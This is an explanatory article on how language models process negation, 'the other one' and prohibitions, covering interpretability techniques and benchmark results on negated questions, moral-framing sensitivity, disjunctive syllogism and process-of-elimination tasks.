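# How language models represent negation, exclusion and "the other one"

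## What do "not", "the other one" and "do not" ask of a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting, over and over, what comes next. Much of the text it has to continue rules something out. A word such as "not" may do this, or the situation in a sentence may do it without any negative word, or a user may forbid something outright. Research on how models handle such cases draws on logic and linguistics for what negation means. For what happens inside the model it draws on mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Three prompts show the range:

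- "What is not the capital of Spain?"
- "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- "Name the capital of France. Do not say Paris."

In each, the model must reject one item and find a replacement. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, use the Spain question to separate the two demands. The model must reject the original answer, "Madrid", which it gives to the same question without "not", and select something else of the same kind, such as another city. The sentence about Mary and John has no negative word, but it also excludes John, because he is the giver and people seldom give drinks to themselves. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) trace this sentence through a small model head by head. They give a procedure that would solve it: collect the names in the text (Mary, John, John), remove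 any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

The instruction about Paris is harder to satisfy, because no other city is the capital of France. A good reply has to identify Paris without naming it, perhaps by describing the city on the Seine where the Eiffel Tower stands. If a model names the next most likely city instead, it follows the instruction but gives a false answer.

### Tokens, logits and softmax

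A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). Each run of the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, for how well it would fit next. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

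Here *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. No separate stage checks the finished answer against the prompt, though the model can write out such a check as text.

Suppose that only three tokens could follow the Spain question, with the invented logits below, and that a component of the model lowers the logit of "Madrid" by 4.

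| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 4 | 84.4% | 0 | 9.0% |
| Barcelona | 2 | 11.4% | 2 | 66.5% |
| Lisbon | 1 | 4.2% | 1 | 24.5% |

The probabilities of "Barcelona" and "Lisbon" both rise almost sixfold, though their logits are unchanged. Their ratio stays at about 2.7 to 1 because it depends only on the difference between their logits. Lowering the logit of "Madrid" therefore makes that answer less likely without favoring any particular alternative, and the token that was already second becomes the most likely. Here that token is a city, but in a real vocabulary of many thousands of tokens it might be "The" or another spelling of "Madrid". The reduction must also be large enough. If the component had lowered the logit by 1 instead of 4, "Madrid" would still be the most likely token, with a probability of 67%.

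The same switch can happen if a component leaves the logit for "Madrid" alone and raises the one for "Barcelona" by 4. "Barcelona" then reaches 88% and "Madrid" falls to 12%, so a drop in the rejected answer's probability doesn't prove that anything lowered its logit. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn about this ambiguity in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. They also point out that adding 2 to one logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They prefer to measure the difference between two logits, such as "Mary" minus "John", which changes by the same amount wherever it starts. That difference still grows whether the logit for "Mary" rises or the one for "John" falls, so they advise checking the individual logits too. A change in an individual logit can also mislead, because adding 1 to every logit leaves all the probabilities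 the same.

### Where the logits come from

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update, with some details left out, as

*h*ˡ = *h*ˡ⁻¹ + *a*ˡ + *f*ˡ

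where *h*ˡ is the vector after layer *l*, *a*ˡ is what the attention heads add and *f*ˡ is what the feed-forward part, the MLP, adds. Since layers only add, information stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it by adding its opposite.

An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that this computation splits into two separable parts. One part compares the current position with the positions available to it and gives each a weight, with the weights summing to one. These weights determine how much the head takes from each position, while the other part determines what information it copies. The output at position *i* is Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ *W* *x*ⱼ, where *A*ᵢⱼ is the weight on position *j*, *x*ⱼ is the vector at that position, and *W* is a matrix specific to that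 head and fixed after training.

This split allows two ways of keeping "John" out of the reply. Earlier heads can change where a name-copying head attends, so that it attends to "Mary" and copies that name instead of "John". Alternatively, a head can attend to "John" and write a vector that lowers the logit of "John". A head that mainly lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to is called a suppression head, or in some papers a negative head.

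The MLP processes each position separately. Because it is non-linear, its response to "not" and "gas" together can differ from the sum of its responses to each alone.

Order matters too, because each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In "Name the capital of France. Do not say Paris", the vectors at "France" are the same as they would be if the text stopped there. Anything the model has computed about the capital by that point doesn't reflect the prohibition, so the exclusion has to happen at a later position. Similarly, the position of "not" has no access to the word that follows it, so the model can combine the two only at that word or later.

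### Why "not" has to combine with something

After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get the logits. With the scale held constant, each logit is a sum of contributions from the model's components. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, observe that this suits a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", where "Colosseum" and "country" can each raise the logit for "Italy" independently. Negation does not fit this pattern of independent contributions.

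Before it computes the logits, a language model has to combine "not" with the phrase it negates. Suppose instead that "not" added a fixed amount to each token's logit, whatever phrase came after it. It would then always change the gap between the logits for "frog" and "dog" by the same amount. But the gap needs to move towards "dog" in "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and towards "frog" in "An animal that is not a mammal is a", so a fixed change can't work for both.

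Zhou and colleagues set out two hypotheses about how a model might do so for prompts of the form "X that is not Y is". Under suppression, the model promotes tokens that go with X and then pushes down those that have property Y. Under construction, it builds a representation of "not Y" that itself promotes suitable answers. For "not gas", this would be a vector that favours "liquid" and "solid". A model could use both mechanisms. With suppression alone, the replacement depends on what else has raised the remaining logits, as in the table, whereas construction raises the logits of suitable replacements directly.

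### What "not Y" leaves open

Even a perfect representation of "not gas" would not single out "solid". "This substance is a gas" and "This substance is not a gas" are contradictories, so exactly one of them is true. "This substance is a gas" and "This substance is a solid" are contraries, so they can both be false but cannot both be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) gives the example of a dog, which cannot be both black and white but may be neither. A claim can have many contraries but, apart from rewordings, only one contradictory, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) takes from the logician Peter Geach.

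A question with "not" in it states a contradictory, which covers everything except the excluded item, but the person asking usually expects a contrary, which is a specific alternative. "Not the capital of Spain" is true of Lisbon, of every village in Spain and of everything that isn't a place. People expect the answer to a question about capitals to be a city, but that expectation comes from habits of conversation and not from the word "not". It still leaves thousands of cities, so a model needs some further basis for choosing one.

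The difficulty disappears when there are only two options. B follows from "A or B" and "not A", which makes "the other one" a definite description. In the sentence about Mary and John, the "or" is unstated, and John might have given the drink to the shopkeeper. The completion "Mary" depends on treating the two named people as the only candidates.

Prohibitions also raise the question of what the negation applies to. "You should not leave" could literally mean that you have no duty to leave, but English speakers take it to mean that you have a duty to stay. "You should leave" and "You should not leave" are therefore contraries, and both are false when leaving is optional. Homer, in *Neg-raising and positive polarity*, explains this by scope: "should" applies to the negated phrase instead of falling under the negation. *A puzzle about scope for restricted deontic modals* (Rabern and Todd, 2023)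 contrasts "She doesn't have to leave", which lifts an obligation, with "She oughtn't to leave", which imposes one. Anselm noted the same pattern in Latin in the twelfth century, remarking that the phrase for "not-should" ordinarily has the stronger sense, although its strict reading is the weaker one.

"Do not say Paris" means "you must not say Paris", not "you need not say Paris". It rules out one word and permits every other, so it doesn't help the model choose a replacement. It also puts the forbidden word into the prompt, where attention heads can find and copy it. Experiments on forbidden words examine the effects of this.

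### Methods for looking inside

Researchers mainly use four techniques to find out which of these possible mechanisms a model uses. Two change the model's computation and two only observe it.

In **ablation**, researchers switch off a component and record how the output changes. They either set the component's output to zero or replace it with its average over many prompts. Wang and colleagues prefer the average because later layers may depend on receiving a typical value. If "Madrid" reappears in the output when a head is switched off, that head helped suppress it on those prompts. The head may have helped even if nothing changes, because other heads sometimes take over when one is switched off.

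**Activation patching** tests what an internal value causes by replacing it with the value from another prompt. For example, one can save a value while the model processes the Spain question with "not", then run the plain question with the saved value swapped in. If the answer moves away from "Madrid", the value was sufficient for the change. Copying the value from the plain question into the negated one tests whether it was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If an effect requires two components together, supplying only one does not produce it, but disrupting either one removes it. If two components duplicate each other, supplying either one produces the effect, but disrupting only one does not remove it. Patching also detects only what differs between the chosen prompts, and its results don't support conclusions about other kinds of prompts.

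**The logit lens** reads an intermediate vector as if it were the final one, which shows the tokens it favours at that depth. According to Lincroft and colleagues, this reveals what information is present, but not whether the model uses it or will output it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, two older open models, the top token under the lens was often the input token in more than half the layers. On such models, if "Paris" appears under the lens at the end of "Do not say Paris", it may be an echo of the prompt rather than a sign that the model is about to say it. To fix this, the paper proposes the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction for each layer.

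**Direct logit attribution** applies the same conversion to the output of a single head or MLP to estimate how much that component adds to or subtracts from each token's logit. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) also splits a head's contribution by the position it came from, which can show, for example, how much of a drop in the logit for "John" comes from attending to "John". The method counts only direct effects, so a head that works by changing where a later head attends may score close to zero.

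Patching and attribution can therefore identify different heads in the same model. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) explains the disagreement for prompts whose worked examples contradict one another. Patching a head that registers the conflict removes the conflict, so the head looks responsible for a resolution that other heads carry out. The same could happen with the Spain question if one head carries "not" forward and a later head lowers the logit for "Madrid". Patching the first head with its value from the plain question would raise that logit again, even though the head never changed it directly. Attribution would identify the later head instead.

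## How often do current models mishandle "not"?

### Early tests

The first large tests used BERT and similar networks, which predate chatbots. BERT, which Google released in 2018, fills in a blank in a sentence instead of continuing it. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted "not" or a similar word by hand into fill-in-the-blank facts and compared each model's predictions for the two versions. The larger version of BERT predicted "fly" for both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___", with slightly more confidence for the second. On the largest group, about 20,000 facts from the database Wikidata, this model's top prediction stayed the same in 45% of the pairs. For a version of ELMo, an older network, the figure was 89%.

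Kassner and Schütze suspected that models mishandle "not" because their training text contains far fewer negated sentences than plain ones. They trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of both. It reproduced 90% of the sentences it had seen but completed only 20% of new ones correctly, whether plain or negated. When they trained it instead to label sentences as true or false, it got every new sentence right, so the network could learn the difference but did not learn it from filling in blanks.

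*Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) tested models that continue text, with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. In one test, the model completes a sentence such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of", and a list gives wrong completions, such as "painkiller" and "drug". The error score is the share of the model's top few predictions, weighted by probability, that are on the list. The score rose with model size, from 0.083 for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to 0.172 for GPT-3, and the smallest model had the lowest score. Errors were much more frequent when the affirmative statement came before the negated one, because the models tended to repeat the preceding text.

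However, that score makes small models look better than they are. Any word that isn't on the list counts as a success, even nonsense, and a model that has never learned that ibuprofen is a painkiller is unlikely to call it one with or without "not". Truong and colleagues concede that the measure is imperfect. Their inference tests, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, don't have this problem, and model size made almost no difference in them.

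Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, did make a difference. On one set of sentence pairs with three possible verdicts, GPT-3 scored 27% and its instruction-tuned relative InstructGPT scored 64%. Adding a reminder to the prompt that the question involved negation raised InstructGPT's score to 67%. But InstructGPT's error score on the fill-in-the-blank test was slightly worse than GPT-3's. InstructGPT also did worse on inferences between general and specific terms, scoring 47% to GPT-3's 54%. These problems test, for example, whether a model recognizes that a man who does not own a dog may still own some other animal. In a small trial, ChatGPT already did well on hard examples from these tests, so Truong and colleagues warned that their main findings might not hold for newer models.

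### The same question with and without "not"

Yoon and colleagues avoid the flaw in the fill-in-the-blank score by negating only the questions that each model has already answered correctly. They ask the negated version separately and check whether the answer changes.

The questions come from six existing benchmarks. PopQA and RippleEdits cover facts about the world, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds supply documents about invented people and places for the model to reason over, and GQA and PTR contain questions about images. A program adds the negation in four forms, so that "Who is the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?" becomes "Who is not", "Who isn't", "Who is never" and "Who is by no means the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?" After filtering, 105,048 pairs remain, about half of them reserved for testing.

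Three measurements follow one another, each using only the cases that passed the one before:

- Original accuracy is the share of plain questions that the model answers correctly.
- The answer change rate is the share of those correct answers that the model replaces with something of different meaning when the question contains a negation.
- The category preservation rate is the share of the changed answers that are still the right kind of thing, such as a person's name or a color.

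| Model | Original accuracy | Changed the answer | Repeated the answer | Changed answers in the right category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 37.4% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 39.7% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 47.1% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 95.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 52.6% | 96.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 46.0% | 54.0% | 93.4% |
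| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 60.9% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 71.1% | 87.2% |

After a question was changed to exclude a previously correct answer, models still repeated that answer in 37 to 71% of cases. When they gave a different answer, it was nearly always in the right category, such as another city or another color. Their difficulty is therefore mostly in dropping the original answer.

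Within the Gemma family, larger models do better here, the opposite of the trend that Truong and colleagues saw in their fill-in-the-blank test. The two commercial models have no clear lead over the open ones. OLMo and Llama cannot process images, so their averages cover only the four text benchmarks. On those four, GPT-5.6 Luna's change rate drops to 42%, below that of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo.

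Results vary widely between benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer in 74% of cases on one image benchmark but in only 35% on SynthWorlds, where no model did better than 43%. SynthWorlds supplies 840 of the 105,048 pairs but counts for a sixth of each six-benchmark average. Excluding it would raise the averages only slightly, to about 65% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 51% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

The grading also ignores whether a changed answer is correct. If a person has two occupations and the model switches from one to the other when asked what that person's occupation is not, the switch counts as a success. Yoon and colleagues rule this out for PhantomWiki by keeping only questions with a single answer, but they describe no such rule for the other five. The change rates may therefore slightly overstate how often models answer correctly.

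GPT-5.6 Luna graded all the answers, including its own. Self-grading is less of a concern here because the main judgment is whether two short answers mean the same thing. Three of the researchers also graded a sample of Gemma 3 12B's answers by hand, and their majority verdict on repetition matched the automatic one in 98% of cases.

### Are the questions too odd?

Hardly anyone needs to ask what is not the capital of Spain. A person who saw the question might assume "not" was a typo, or that the writer meant "Isn't Madrid the capital of Spain?", and answer "Madrid". If models do the same, the benchmark counts a sensible interpretation as a failure.

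The researchers did not measure how people answer the negated questions, so there is no human repetition rate to compare with the models' 37 to 71%. To validate the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna checked each one for correct grammar, a single clear reading, and whether the negation applied to the whole statement. Its instructions were to judge grammar, "not naturalness or pragmatic plausibility", and not to penalize unusual questions. The check removed 17% of the original 126,756 pairs, mostly because "never" adds a claim about time. Three of the researchers then reviewed 240 examples by the same criteria.

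Some earlier results suggest that the oddness of the test sentences matters. Kassner and Schütze found that after "The capital of X is not", models' top predictions were words like "listed", "known" and "mentioned". They considered this appropriate because such sentences are more common than ones that name a city. Training text therefore contains few examples of the continuation the benchmark requires. Truong and colleagues also cite a dissenting study by Gubelmann and Handschuh, who compared closely matched sentences and concluded that models do respond to negation and struggle more with the artificial setting of the tests.

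Other results show that oddness cannot be the whole explanation. RippleEdits uses unfinished statements instead of questions, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not". A model that adds "association football player" has produced a false sentence, so the repetition is harder to excuse as a helpful repair. All eight models repeated themselves more often on these statements than on PopQA's questions. The rates were 49% and 34% for Claude Sonnet 5, and 87% and 57% for Llama 3.1 8B. The two benchmarks cover different facts, so the format may not be the only cause of the difference.

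Zhou and colleagues find a similar weakness with ordinary phrases, such as "An animal that is not a mammal is a". They tested six models without instruction tuning. All six scored at least 89% on the plain versions of the prompts and did far worse on the negated versions. Yet the measure of whether a model responds to "not" at all stayed above 95%. The word nearly always changed the models' scores for the possible answers, but often too little to change which answer ranked first.

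A clearer wording could show how much of the repetition comes from misunderstanding. *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022), an early test on nine datasets, replaced requests for a correct answer with requests for an incorrect one, which nobody could mistake for a typing error. Yoon and colleagues also built a version that told models to pick an incorrect option, but left it out of the final benchmark. Without that comparison, the 37 to 71% shows how models respond to one unusual kind of question. It is a poor estimate of how often models mishandle "not" in everyday use, where the context normally makes clear what the speaker wants to exclude. Everyday negation also takes many more forms than these four. *CONDAQA* (2022), a reading test built on whole paragraphs, contains more than 200 negation expressions.

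It is also unclear how much the models reasoned before answering. Many current models can write out intermediate steps first. Yoon and colleagues report that they took the most likely token at each step for the open models, but they give no reasoning settings for any model, open or commercial. This could matter a good deal, because a model that first writes "The capital is Madrid, so I need a different city" can then check its next candidate against the excluded one. Some models get perfect scores on formally worded negation problems, so a high repetition rate on short factual questions does not mean that a model cannot handle "not".

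### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

The wording of a negation can matter as much as its presence. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models short problems about what is likely. In a typical problem, the premise is that Savir must be at the party, and the model has to say whether it is true that Savir will probably be there. The researchers then negated the question in two ways, "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it not correct that...?", and did the same with "invalid" and "not valid". They scored both wordings as equivalent, with the same correct answer.

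Across all the models, accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with the separate word "not". The prefix did better in 25 of the 29. Some of the largest gaps were in the strongest models:

| Model | "Incorrect" or "invalid" | "Not correct" or "not valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% |
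| GPT-oss 120B | 69.5% | 44.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17.5% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give about 50%, so it must have been giving the opposite of the expected answer fairly consistently. A simple explanation is that "Is it not correct that Savir will probably be there?" is a normal way in English to ask someone to agree that he will, and a person who agrees says "yes". Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this reading, but they score answers based on it as errors.

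If the second reading were used to score the "not" questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would get about 82%, Claude Opus 4.7 about 79% and Gemma 4 12B about 86%, each at least as good as its score with the prefix. Much of the gap could therefore come from models answering the question as many English speakers would understand it.

This explains only some of the results. "Does it not follow that...?" also invites agreement, and accuracy on it was only 29%, as the second reading predicts. But "Is it not probable that Savir will be at the party?" invites agreement just as strongly, and accuracy on it was 57%, about the same as with "incorrect". Hasan and colleagues conclude that the trouble comes from placing "not" inside the phrase that asks about the inference, rather than from the word itself.

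They also show that a poor score on negated questions may have nothing to do with negation. Many of the smaller models mostly gave the same answer regardless of the problem. Qwen3 0.6B was right on 99.7% of the plain questions where the answer was "yes" and on 3% of those where it was "no". To detect this, the researchers compute a model's accuracy separately for each answer and report the lower figure, which would be 50% for random guessing. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above that, and only 10 did when the researchers left out the negated questions. The researchers switched off written reasoning where a model allowed it and otherwise set it to its lowest level.

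### "Should" and "should not"

A preference for one reply also matters when interpreting tests of moral judgment. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, such as whether a poor repairman should rob a store to pay for surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability. A proposal followed each dilemma, and the model had to reply "agree" or "disagree". The proposal took four forms: two simple statements about the action and two longer ones that also mentioned its goal. They sampled each combination of model, dilemma and form 30 times, collecting about 27,000 decisions.

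To compare the forms, Elkins and Chun convert each reply into a verdict on the action. Agreeing that the man should rob the store counts as endorsing the robbery, and so does disagreeing that he should not. They call the result proxy endorsement, because it stands in for what the model thinks of the action. A model with a stable opinion should have about the same rate in every form. Their Negation Sensitivity Index measures how far it departs from that:

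NSI = max *P*(*f*) − min *P*(*f*)

where *P*(*f*) is the proxy endorsement rate for form *f*. An index of 0 means that the wording makes no difference, and an index of 1 means that it reverses the verdict completely.

The table gives the rates for three groups of models. For the small open models, which have between 1 and 4 billion parameters, it also shows how often they replied "agree". Readers can calculate this from the proxy by reversing the conversion.

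| Proposal | Small open models: replied "agree" | Small open models: proxy endorsement | US commercial models: proxy endorsement | Chinese models: proxy endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They should do it | 24% | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| They should not do it | 23% | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| They should pursue the goal even if it means they must do it | 31% | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| They should not pursue the goal if it means they must do it | 0% | 100% | 57% | 44% |

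For the small open models as a group, the index is 1.00 − 0.24 = 0.76 over all four forms and 0.77 − 0.24 = 0.53 over the two simple forms. The second figure is the better measure of negation because the longer proposals differ in more than the word "not". Over the simple forms, the index is 0.09 for the US group and 0.16 for the Chinese group.

Group averages can hide large shifts in individual models. Over all four forms, the models range from 0.18 for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to 0.86 for Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 1B. Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, reaches 0.71.

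The small open models agreed with "should" 24% of the time and with "should not" 23% of the time, so they disagreed with about three quarters of the proposals whichever wording was used. The conversion counts each disagreement with "should not" as an endorsement, so the 77% seems to reflect a general tendency to disagree, not a tendency to recommend actions the models are told are wrong. Elkins and Chun also capture this with a second measure, which adds the two agreement rates and subtracts 1, giving 0 for a model that always agrees with exactly one of the two proposals. The small open models score −0.54, compared with −0.08 for the US models and +0.16 for the Chinese ones.

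A model can disagree with both proposals without contradicting itself, because "should" and "should not" are contraries, and both are false if the action is optional. The models almost never took this position. Two trained annotators read 198 of the responses, including the short explanations after each decision, and only one response was classified as calling the action permissible but not required.

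The annotators mainly checked the proxy itself. Of the 102 responses it counted as endorsements, 39 (38%) were not. In 25 of those 39, the explanation opposed the action. In some of the others, the model said that it depended on the circumstances or refused to judge. The proxy over-counted most for the longest negated proposal, at 46%, and was least reliable for the small open models, which had the most striking figures.

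The corrected estimates of real endorsement, for all the models together, are 34% for "should", 26% for "should not" and 42% for the longest negated proposal. These estimates still vary with the wording, but they are far below 77% or 100%, and endorsement falls with the simple "should not" instead of rising.

Part of the problem may be that the prompt presents a scenario and a proposal and asks for a decision without specifying what "agree" refers to. A model that replies "disagree" to "should not rob the store" could be rejecting the sentence or disapproving of the robbery. In this dilemma, US commercial models' proxy endorsement of the robbery rises from 40% to 98% when "not" is added to the proposal. It seems more likely that many of them were objecting to robbery than that nearly all of them favored it. Those models still failed to answer the question as put, and their replies would mislead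 anyone who relied on the one-word decision. The decision and the explanation contradicted each other in 13% of the responses that the annotators read, and in 32% of those from small open models.

The required format made such contradictions more likely because models had to give their decision before explaining it. Models that reason before replying may avoid some of this. Grok 4.1 had an index of 0.20 with reasoning enabled and 0.47 without it, though this is a single pair of models. Random variation between samples does not explain the instability, since the index did not fall when the researchers made the models' output as deterministic as they could.

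The subject of the dilemma may also affect the index. It averaged 0.65 for financial dilemmas and 0.36 for medical ones, but each field had only two dilemmas, so Elkins and Chun treat the difference as something to study further.

An earlier version of the study, from January 2026, was titled *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*. Hasan and colleagues cite it as finding that open models endorse prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under the compound form. The revised version doesn't support that description. Its figures are upper limits on endorsement, and the models gave opinions on what somebody else should do; they were not themselves ordered not to act. Elkins and Chun state that they did not test whether models obey instructions, and that a link between unstable opinions and broken prohibitions remains a hypothesis.

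## Can models reach an answer by ruling out the others?

Excluding options can also lead to an answer. If the keys are in the car or the kitchen, and they are not in the car, they are in the kitchen. Logicians call this form of argument (A or B; not A; so B) a disjunctive syllogism. Process of elimination extends it to longer lists, rejecting options until only one remains.

Ruling out the alternatives identifies the answer only if the list of options is complete. If the keys could be in the car, the kitchen or a coat pocket, searching the car does not show that they are in the kitchen. Multiple-choice exams normally meet this condition and also have only one correct option per question, so picking the correct option and ruling out the others should give the same answer. Researchers can test whether they do for a language model.

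### Disjunctive syllogism

Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, tested 12 models and a group of people on short arguments about everyday events. In one argument, the premises are that Jane is watching a show or John is reading a book, and that Jane isn't watching a show. The question is whether it follows that John is reading. A second version replaces the first premise with a logically equivalent one, "If Jane isn't watching a show, then John is reading a book". In a third version, which is a fallacy, the second premise is that Jane is watching a show and the conclusion is that John isn't reading, although he could be reading while she watches.

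| | A or B; not A; so B | If not A, then B; not A; so B | A or B; A; so not B (fallacy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 90% | 100% | 92% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 96% | 87% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 77% | 88% |
| Llama 2 70B | 45% | 85% | 78% |
| People | 69% | 90% | 59% |

For the open models, these figures are the average probability of the correct answer when only "Yes" and "No" count. For o1 and Gemini, they are the share of correct answers on a sample. The averages include versions about what is possible or certain, and o1 made all its errors on the versions about certainty.

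Llama 2 70B did far worse with "or" than with "if", and people also found "or" harder. The scores in the fallacy column partly depend on how the reader takes "or", which in English often suggests that only one of two things is true. On that reading the third argument is valid, so Gemini's 66% may include some reasonable answers.

Models still make errors with the rule in formal notation, where "or" has a fixed meaning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that every model misapplied it at some point, some more often than others. The rule needs a second premise that is the opposite of one of the two options, so "not A or B" and "A" together give "B". Models often confused opposites with negations. "A" and "not A" are opposites, but only "not A" is the negation of the other.

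### Process of elimination

Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023) ran the first direct test of whether models can reason towards wrong options, in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*. They reduced commonsense and science questions to two options and asked for either the correct one or the incorrect one. They tested GPT-3.5 and six open models with 7 to 180 billion parameters, giving ten worked examples in each prompt. Every model was less accurate when asked for the incorrect option, on all four datasets and with or without written reasoning. Some of the smaller models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, though the gap in accuracy between the two tasks narrowed as models grew.

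On one commonsense dataset, GPT-3.5 repeated its direct answer 97.6% of the time when it reasoned in writing, but its elimination answer matched its direct answer only 86.0% of the time, so random variation does not explain the mismatch. Written reasoning did not reliably improve elimination either. It raised accuracy in 10 of the 12 combinations of LLaMA-2 model and dataset, 2 of the 4 for GPT-3.5 and none of the 12 for Falcon.

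The task itself is part of the difficulty. The worked examples gave reasons against one option without discussing the other, which is sometimes impossible. If the question is "What is 2 + 2 × 2?" and the options are 4 and 6, it is hard to show that 4 is wrong without calculating that the answer is 6. Balepur and colleagues avoided arithmetic for this reason, but some of their questions already contained "not", so the model had to find the wrong answer to a negated question. Many of the faulty explanations they examined came from these questions.

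Errors also accumulate over longer lists. If each rejection has a 95% chance of leaving the correct option in place, that option remains after three rejections about 86% of the time (0.95³). When Balepur and colleagues had LLaMA-2 models eliminate options one by one from full questions, accuracy fell with each step.

*PoE* (Ma and Du, 2023) got better results by having software carry out the exclusion, so the model never has to name a wrong answer or process an instruction containing "not". The model scores every option, and the program discards those below the average. With invented scores of 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, the average is 0.25, so the first two options remain. The program then replaces the discarded options with a blank marker, has the model score the list again, and sets the discarded options' scores to minus infinity so that their probability is exactly zero.

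For FLAN-T5-XL, a model with 3 billion parameters, this method raised accuracy from 50.0% to 68.8% on a set of logical arguments and from 39.8% to 53.6% on ordering puzzles. It lowered accuracy on riddles from 55.1% to 49.0%. Ma and Du suggest that the method works better for logic than for commonsense, but they used only 100 questions from each of their eight main tasks. One of the largest gains, on a task about combining concepts, also became a 13-point loss when ChatGPT made the final choice.

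More recent models no longer consistently score lower when asked to eliminate options. In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen-2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B which options were correct or which were incorrect. On a selection of exam subjects, Qwen scored 65.5% when asked for the correct options and 65.4% when asked for the incorrect ones, while GLM did slightly better when asked for the incorrect ones. On Chinese medical questions, both models scored 2 to 3 points lower when asked for the incorrect options.

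The totals were similar, but the models got partly different questions right under the two wordings. Of the questions that a model got right under at least one wording, it got 73 to 79% right under both. On the exam subjects, Qwen answered about 18% of all questions correctly under only one wording. Gao and colleagues then copied an internal vector at the end of the prompt from one wording to the other, which raised the overlap to between 77 and 82%. The vector therefore affects the answer, but any change of wording might produce some of the original disagreement.

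Telling models to eliminate options can still lower their accuracy. When *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) had models answer questions about images by rejecting three options and keeping the fourth, every model became less accurate. Their reasons for rejecting options sounded plausible but often had no basis in the image.

Models seem to do better when they choose how to reason and elimination is only one of the steps. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) found that models moved towards elimination in their written solutions, working through the evidence trial by trial to narrow the possibilities. *Large Decision Models* (2026) compares answers given after written reasoning with answers read off in a single pass. It attributes gains of 10 points on medical questions, 9 on logic questions and 6 on general exam questions to eliminating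 options. A model that reasons freely can switch to calculating or recalling the answer when elimination stalls, but the image study required three rejections every time.

### "None of the above"

Adding "None of the above" makes any list of options complete, because this option is correct exactly when all the others are wrong. It names no answer that a model could recognize as correct. To choose it for a good reason, a model has to reject every other option, or work out the answer and find that it isn't listed.

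*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on exam questions in which "None of the above" replaced the correct answer. All the models reasoned in writing before answering. Accuracy typically fell by 30 to 50%, though DeepSeek-V3 fell a little less, from 90.8% to 65.7%. When the phrase replaced a wrong option instead, scores stayed close to normal, so the presence of the phrase alone does not explain the drop.

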